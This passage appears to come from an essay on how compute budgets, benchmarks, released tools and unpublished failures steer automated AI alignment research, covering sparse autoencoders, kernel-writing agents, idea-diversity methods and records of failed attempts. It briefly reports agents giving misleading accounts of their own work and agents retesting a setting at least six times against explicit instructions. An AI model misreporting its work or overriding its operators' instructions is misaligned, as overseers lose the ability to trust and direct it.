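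Limited computing time can make a method the right one to try and later lead people to overrate it. Suppose a researcher has 100 hours of computing time. Each version of method A takes an hour to test and has a 2% chance of working, while each version of method B takes 100 hours and has a 20% chance. The researcher should choose A, because testing 100 versions of it gives an 87% chance of at least one success, and there is only time to test one version of B. But people who later see that A worked and B did not may decide that A was the better idea, though each version of B was ten times as likely to succeed. They may still believe this after faster hardware has removed the reason for choosing A.

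Researchers can also try to change the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. A small field has little influence over what manufacturers build. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and manufacturers need uses that will last more than three years.

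### Small models, short runs and existing benchmarks

The two Anthropic studies of automated researchers had similar constraints. Wen and colleagues chose their two small models partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. Reinforcement learning and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, mostly failed at that size, though both might work on more capable models. Chen and colleagues used models of two to seven billion parameters and kept training to about half an hour per method.

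Short runs let agents try many methods, but they exclude methods that need long training. In 48 hours, an agent has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs. A method that needed two days of training would take all of that time, and the rules did not allow such a long run.

Some evidence suggests that working on small models did not mislead the agents much. Chen and colleagues applied the leading methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still reduced the misbehaviour. They also had 12 agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion, and those agents made progress on all ten failures together. However, the comparison across sizes covered only methods that had already done well on a small model, so it could not find methods that work only on large ones. To look for those, researchers could take a sample of the methods that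 failed on small models, including the ones based on reinforcement learning, and try them on a much larger model.

The available benchmarks limit the work in a similar way. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents that improve scores have nothing to work on. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each measurement is slow, and many may be needed. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

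These limits differ from a mistaken belief because people set them knowingly and for good practical reasons. But agents may write up hundreds of methods that suit small models and short runs, and later agents may mistake the dominance of those methods for evidence about alignment in general.

### Sparse autoencoders

Released software seems to have influenced at least one line of alignment work among people. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a language model is using, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out, it takes the list of numbers x that describes the model's internal activity at one point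 and computes a much longer list:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

M and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder then computes an approximation of x from c. Training rewards a close approximation while keeping most entries of c at zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will stand for one concept a person can recognise.

Sparse autoencoders became popular in about autumn 2023. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to study their basic science. Training a full set was expensive, which limited what people outside companies could do. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, which included sparse autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models and selected layers of a third. Outside researchers could then study sparse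 autoencoders for free, but would have to pay to train comparable tools based on another idea.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly in a practical test. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single entry from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

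In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They tested sparse autoencoders in four difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and could match their apparent advantages with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

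Part of the trouble was that sparse autoencoders had a convenient score. According to the same post, most studies had judged them by indirect measures such as how accurately they rebuild a model's activity, which anyone can calculate without deciding what the tool is for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders rebuild the activity better, but their results on practical tasks often level off or get worse. A team of agents told to raise the rebuilding score could have kept raising it for a long time without making the autoencoders more useful.

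It is still debatable whether the field over-invested. *Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, points out that the failures come from tasks where people already know what concept they are looking for, and argues that the method is better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe at spotting harmful requests. He thought some of the negative results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general.

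Enthusiasm for the method began almost a year before the free tools came out, and nobody can say how many people would have worked on something else without them. The tools also made the method easier to test, and the team that released them published the most prominent negative result about a year and a half after the method became popular. That was quick compared with the medical cases. But later in 2025 Google released a second suite, for models of up to 27 billion parameters, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses it. Researchers who want to examine a model's internals still have more ready-made tools for this method than for most others.

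### Agents that write code for processors

If writing software comes to take very little work, a research idea's success should depend less on what existing libraries support. The best evidence concerns kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. A new kind of network often needs new kernels, and without good ones its design may seem slow when the code is the problem.

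*KernelBench* (2025) reported that AI had limited success at writing efficient kernels in early 2025, probably because training data contained few examples and the best code differs between chips. According to *AutoSci* (2026), models at the time matched the standard library, PyTorch, on fewer than 20% of the benchmark's tasks.

By October 2026 the best model was better than the experts. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks taken from widely used AI software. A score of 1 means the kernels ran as fast as the first working versions written by another model, Claude Fable 5, and higher scores mean faster kernels.

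| Who wrote the kernels | Without expert advice | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |

*Results from Li and colleagues. Human experts' kernels scored 2.33 and plain PyTorch 0.056.*

Expert kernels were about 40 times as fast as plain PyTorch, so an idea used to be at a very large disadvantage if no specialist wrote kernels for it. An agent can now remove much of that disadvantage, at least for operations like these. The advice, which explained the design of the experts' kernels without showing the code, helped every model. For Astra, most of the benefit came from the high-level algorithmic idea. Human ideas therefore still helped even where the agent had already beaten the human result. However, all 26 operations came from mainstream designs, and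 the models may have seen similar code in training, so an operation that nobody has written before could be harder.

Agents can also write the basic software for an unusual chip. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, used openly available models to write PyTorch operations for a chip that Meta designed for its own use. Over several runs, the system produced working versions of 481 of 568 operations. A run on 200 chips was 95% complete within two hours, and the team expects such work to take hours instead of months. In a single run for a future chip that existed only in simulation, the system covered 73% of the operations. The team tested the code for correctness and left its speed for later. Even so, a chip that arrives with most of its software avoids one of the problems that hampered the neural network chips of the 1990s.

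The most popular hardware keeps an advantage. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents write the same 110 operations for six makes of chip. One agent got 87% of them right on an Nvidia chip and 25% on a chip from Iluvatar CoreX. A stronger agent got between 83% and 96% right on every chip, but it used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and up to twice as much time on the other five as on Nvidia's. On one of those five, its code ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the reference versions. Results differ even between Nvidia's own chips. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the share of correct AI-written kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on one Nvidia chip to 76% on another. Both studies used older models than Astra, so the gaps may have narrowed. Even if they haven't, doubling an agent's effort is a much smaller barrier than months of work by rare specialists.

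### Cheap code and quick scores

Faster coding makes unusual ideas possible to try, but agents may still avoid them. Suppose a conventional method takes one day to write and half an hour to run, while an unusual one takes 60 days to write and two days to run. The unusual method takes 62 days in all, about 61 times as long as the conventional one. If agents write code 100 times faster, the unusual method takes 2.6 days, which is short enough for almost any laboratory to try it. But the conventional one now takes about 44 minutes, so the unusual method takes 84 times as long. An agent that tries to raise its score as fast as possible has even less reason to choose the unusual method than a person had before.

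Which effect matters more depends on what was holding an idea back. Having agents write code helps most when an idea lacked only software, as a new network design might. It helps less with methods that need large models or long training runs, which probably include the reinforcement learning methods in the Anthropic studies. It helps little with a failure that nobody knows how to measure, although agents can help build a benchmark once someone has recorded a few examples. Chips also remain slow and expensive to design and manufacture, however quickly agents write their software.

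For alignment, the limits that people set on a search may soon matter more than the libraries they leave behind. In the August study, a person chose the half-hour training time and the size of the models, and raising either would have required more computing power but no new idea. To learn what its agents are missing, a laboratory could give some of them a budget for a few long runs on a large model and compare them only with one another, not with agents that get a new score every half-hour.

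## Tests of diversity and recorded failures as safeguards

A separate budget for long runs would protect methods that are slow to test. But a field can also neglect an approach because nobody proposes it or because an early attempt failed. Pursuing several lines of research at once and keeping records of what failed might guard against this. Researchers have tested small versions of both safeguards, mostly on single ideas or tasks rather than whole research agendas.

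### Planning for variety

One way to get varied ideas from a model is to divide up the possibilities before it has produced any. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested this with pools of 150 ideas:

1. A single planning request asks the model for five broad directions.
2. A program allots 30 of the 150 ideas to each direction.
3. The model writes each idea separately. It sees the task and one direction but no other ideas, so there is nothing for it to anchor on.
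4. Each request also asks for an idea that stands out from other likely responses to the same task.

For weak-to-strong training, the planning request might return directions such as filtering the weak labels or examining the strong model's internal activity.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine distance between pairs of ideas. The method raised this distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with asking 150 times for a novel idea. Asking for ideas that stand out, without the planning step, raised it by only 0.04 to 0.06. When they sorted the ideas into clusters, about seven ideas from a planned pool were spread as evenly across them as all 150 from an ordinary pool.

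They also tried generating a first batch of ideas, then showing the model a few of them and asking for something different. With GPT-5.4, this produced practically the same variety as planning but used 3.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary method, compared with 1.6 times for planning.

Automatic quality scores mostly rose, and none fell. But the tasks were to write eight-sentence stories and advertising slogans, and to think of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe. Quality could suffer more in research, because research ideas, unlike stories, have to work, and many fail when somebody tries them.

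The model also chooses the five directions, so an approach missing from its list gets none of the 150 ideas. People could add directions, as they did in Anthropic's April study. Varying the framing is harder, because if people ask the model how to raise PGR, all five directions will be ways to raise PGR. They could ask for five definitions of the problem instead, but then they couldn't compare the results on a single score.

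Variety can also conflict with giving people projects that suit them. Xu and colleagues followed their pilot with a test on 95 AI researchers. A model wrote five possible directions for each researcher and rated how well each one fitted that person's skills and knowledge. A program then chose one direction per person, one at a time, by the highest value of:

score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

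A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62, so it ranks below one with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4, which scores 0.67. Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting direction, this rule reduced the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. Average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773, although a language model rather than the researchers themselves judged it. Choosing for variety alone clearly reduced fit.

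When Xu and colleagues used a more capable model to write the candidates, the best-fitting directions were more alike (0.689). This kind of correction may therefore be more necessary for better models. A laboratory could use the same rule to assign agents to research directions, replacing personal fit with an estimate of each direction's promise.

### Variety within teams

Agents that start with different ideas may still converge once they communicate, as they did in Anthropic's August study. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined how a team's organisation affects this convergence. The researchers had agents discuss a topic and then write a research proposal together. They collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical proposals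 would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10.

Teams of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.1 for diversity. Teams playing experts from different disciplines scored 4.7, though a language model rated their proposals somewhat better, at 8.5 out of ten compared with 7.9 for the junior teams. Expertise alone does not seem to have caused the narrowing, because agents playing senior researchers produced more variety than juniors when all of them talked as equals. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

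Adding agents to a team increased variety very little. As teams grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having all the agents write down ideas before reading anyone else's produced the most variety at the start, and splitting a team into subgroups kept disagreement going for longer. Both results fit Zollman's argument for limiting communication, but the effect may depend on the model, since subgroups seemed to reduce variety with o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

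### Mixing different models

Using several models may not prevent convergence. In the same study, teams that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed much the same pattern as teams built on one model. But those teams worked together only briefly, and differences between models may matter more when each generation learns from what the previous one wrote.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with very small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a model with about 125 million parameters. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies and trained them on it. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models still predicted real Wikipedia text.

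Over the first two or three rounds, a single model did best because it was trained on all the original text. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen models started badly because each had little text, but they improved over time. When the models were nearly three times as large, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but several models still did better in the long run.

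Predicting Wikipedia is very different from choosing good research directions. Commercial models may also add less variety than separate training data did here, because their preferences among papers are strongly correlated. If the result does apply to choosing research directions, the value of diversity depends on how long the research will continue. Someone who thinks the next two generations of models will decide whether AI is safe has more reason to concentrate on the best current approach than someone who thinks it will take ten.

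### Which agendas are still active

People need to know which research agendas exist if they are to keep several going. The broadest recent survey is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It organises about 800 links from a year of alignment papers and forum posts, and each entry took about two hours. The entry on *Pragmatic interpretability*, for example, explains how simple tools for examining models might make AI safer, names some of the people involved and estimates how many work on it.

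The review's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, puts the field's growth at about 20% a year. Its *Orthodox Problems* page counts the agendas that could address each of several core difficulties. There are 24 for specifying human values but only six for corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown.

Such counts are a rough guide to how the field divides its effort, because one agenda may have fifty people and another only one. The reviewers also split some agendas and merged others, which changes the count without changing the research. The counts also don't show how money is divided among agendas, which a funder trying to keep neglected ones going would need to know.

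Governments and institutions also map safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, arranges research partly by the stages of making a system safe, from specifying its purpose to building it and verifying that it works as specified. A list organised this way can help readers find a stage that nobody is working on, but it is less useful for noticing that everyone working on a stage has taken the same approach.

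The reviewers moved inactive agendas to a section called the "Graveyard". An agenda can become inactive because its central idea failed or because its only researcher took another job. If somebody had already written a good description of the agenda, agents could resume it later, as Vladimir_Nesov hoped they would.

### Whether spreading effort wastes it

One objection to pursuing many agendas is that alignment has few experienced researchers and limited computing power, so each agenda could get too little to achieve anything. Some research has a minimum useful size. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, and a direction yields nothing until it receives 30. The laboratory can support three directions, but if it divides the computing power equally among ten, it will learn nothing from any of them.

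The objection is weaker where agents can make progress with small experiments. In Anthropic's April study, spreading out did not seem to slow the directed team, since it beat an undirected team of the same size. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good research taste on such problems, since trying a wide variety of things and seeing which score well may be enough.

Small tests of neglected directions are also cheap. At the prices in Anthropic's August study, running twenty teams of five agents for two days, with each team on a different neglected direction, would cost about $19,000 plus the computing power for training. That is roughly the total cost of the April study.

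People still have to judge what the agents find. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, but those methods were scored. For an agenda in decision theory, an expert might have to read every argument. Human judgement is therefore likely to be scarcer than agent labour. A laboratory could use agents to keep many scored directions going at low cost and save its experts for a few agendas that have no score.

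### What published papers leave out

Keeping a direction open is useful only if people can find out what has already been tried, and published papers are a poor guide to that. The clearest evidence comes from registered reports, which are studies that a journal accepts or rejects based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

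Suppose that ordinary studies also succeed 44% of the time and that every success is published. Out of 100 studies, 44 would succeed and 56 would fail. For successes to make up 96% of the published papers, only about two of the 56 failures could be published. Fewer failures are probably missing in practice, because researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and because some ordinary studies turn a failure into a success through flexible analysis.

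Other fields show similar differences. In *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (2026), Tsai, Cheng and colleagues found that traditional sport science articles supported 79% of their hypotheses, while registered reports supported 54%. The sample included only ten registered reports, and the gap was smaller and statistically uncertain when the researchers counted just the first hypothesis in each paper (86% and 70%). In *Study preregistration* (2026), Wiseman and Watt compared experiments in parapsychology, which looks for effects such as telepathy. They found significant results in 46.6% of ordinary experiments and 16% of those whose researchers had registered a plan in advance.

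Researchers hold back many failures. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers for *The state of null results*. Among those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. One respondent, a materials scientist, had published evidence that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. Work on it then practically stopped, so there were few later papers to cite the refutation. A language model trained on that literature would learn from many hopeful papers and one rarely cited refutation.

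Automated researchers could supply many of the missing records of failed attempts. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents record every failed method and unsuccessful setting by default, and suggest using these logs as training data for later agents and as a searchable archive. If a paper on the August study described only the best method for each alignment failure, it would omit 1,591 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed.

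Reports can still omit failed runs even when the logs are complete. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), agents produce no result in a meaningful share of runs, and researchers commonly average only the successful ones.

### Giving agents records of past failures

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), Wang tested whether such records help. After an agent failed at a task, a second agent examined its code and output and wrote a short record of what had gone wrong and what to try instead. Later agents had to explicitly accept or reject each record before planning an experiment. Having a separate agent write the record is sensible because the agents in Epoch AI's test gave misleading accounts of their own work.

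On 38 scientific programming tasks, agents solved 12 at the first attempt. Fresh agents with no record also solved 12, while those with a record of one failure solved 14. Agents that saw the code and errors from their own earlier attempts solved 17 within three attempts. Agents that received a record summarising three failed attempts solved 18, but this took one more attempt and nearly twice as many tokens in total. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

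A second experiment used three unfamiliar problems about interacting waves. Agents solved none of them without records, one with records of earlier successes, and all three with records of earlier failures. But the failure records also contained advice, and for one problem they included a setting that had already worked from the same starting conditions, which gave the agent part of the answer. The records also helped agents solve two of four problems about a different kind of wave. Agents without records solved none of those four.

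A larger study found less lasting benefit from experience in general. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine learning tasks, most with a 30-minute limit. Each agent worked through every series twice, once keeping its files and conversation from earlier tasks and once starting each task afresh. Agents with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through a task, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

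Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents written lessons from earlier tasks. For two of the four agents tested, lessons from an unrelated series improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. In some runs, the lessons made the results worse. For example, one agent kept using a weaker type of model because its notes recommended that type in great detail.

Agents can also ignore a record. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that agents should not test it again. The agents tested it at least six times, reasoning that the context had changed.

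### When an old failure no longer applies

Sometimes a failure recorded in one context doesn't apply in another. One of Wang's tasks was to predict one person's brain signals from another's. Three attempts with neural networks ran out of time on an ordinary processor. The agent that wrote the record identified the processor as the bottleneck and recommended a simple linear method, which worked. If it had written only that neural networks fail at this task, later agents with faster chips might have wrongly ruled out neural networks.

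Alignment research is especially prone to this mistake because so much of it uses small models. If later agents read thousands of logs from small models, they could abandon directions, such as reinforcement learning, that may need a strong model.

A useful record therefore has to show how far a failure extends. Wang's format distinguishes a faulty implementation from a faulty method, a local failure from a general one, and a contradicted idea from an inconclusive test. It has no separate field for the model's size or the computing power used, and alignment research would need both. An invented record for the weak-to-strong problem might look like this:

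| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning on the strong model's own answers |
| Conditions | Chat preference data, two hours of training per run |
| Model size | Teacher 0.5 billion parameters, student 4 billion |
| Result | PGR of 0.05, averaged over three runs |
| Reason for stopping | The student rarely produced an answer good enough to reward |
| How far the failure extends | Models of this size |
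| When to try again | When a model produces a good answer at least one time in ten |

It helps to record the measured result as well as the explanation. On one task in *Organon* (2026), agents that managed their own shared memory began storing each report with its score, so that later agents could tell real improvements from ideas that only sounded good.

Recording why work on a method stopped helps people decide whether to test it again. Suppose a log contains 1,000 failed methods, of which 20 would work on a stronger model. Testing 50 at random would find one of the 20 on average. If researchers recorded that they stopped work on 100 of the methods because the model was too weak, and 15 of the 20 are among them, testing 50 of those 100 at random would find seven or eight on average.

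Sharing every failure with every agent could also undermine the first safeguard, because a few unlucky results could lead all of them to abandon a good direction, as in Zollman's medical example. A laboratory could avoid this by withholding the log from a few agents, or by requiring several independent failures before agents abandon a direction. Some agents would then repeat old mistakes, but a direction that failed through bad luck would get another chance.
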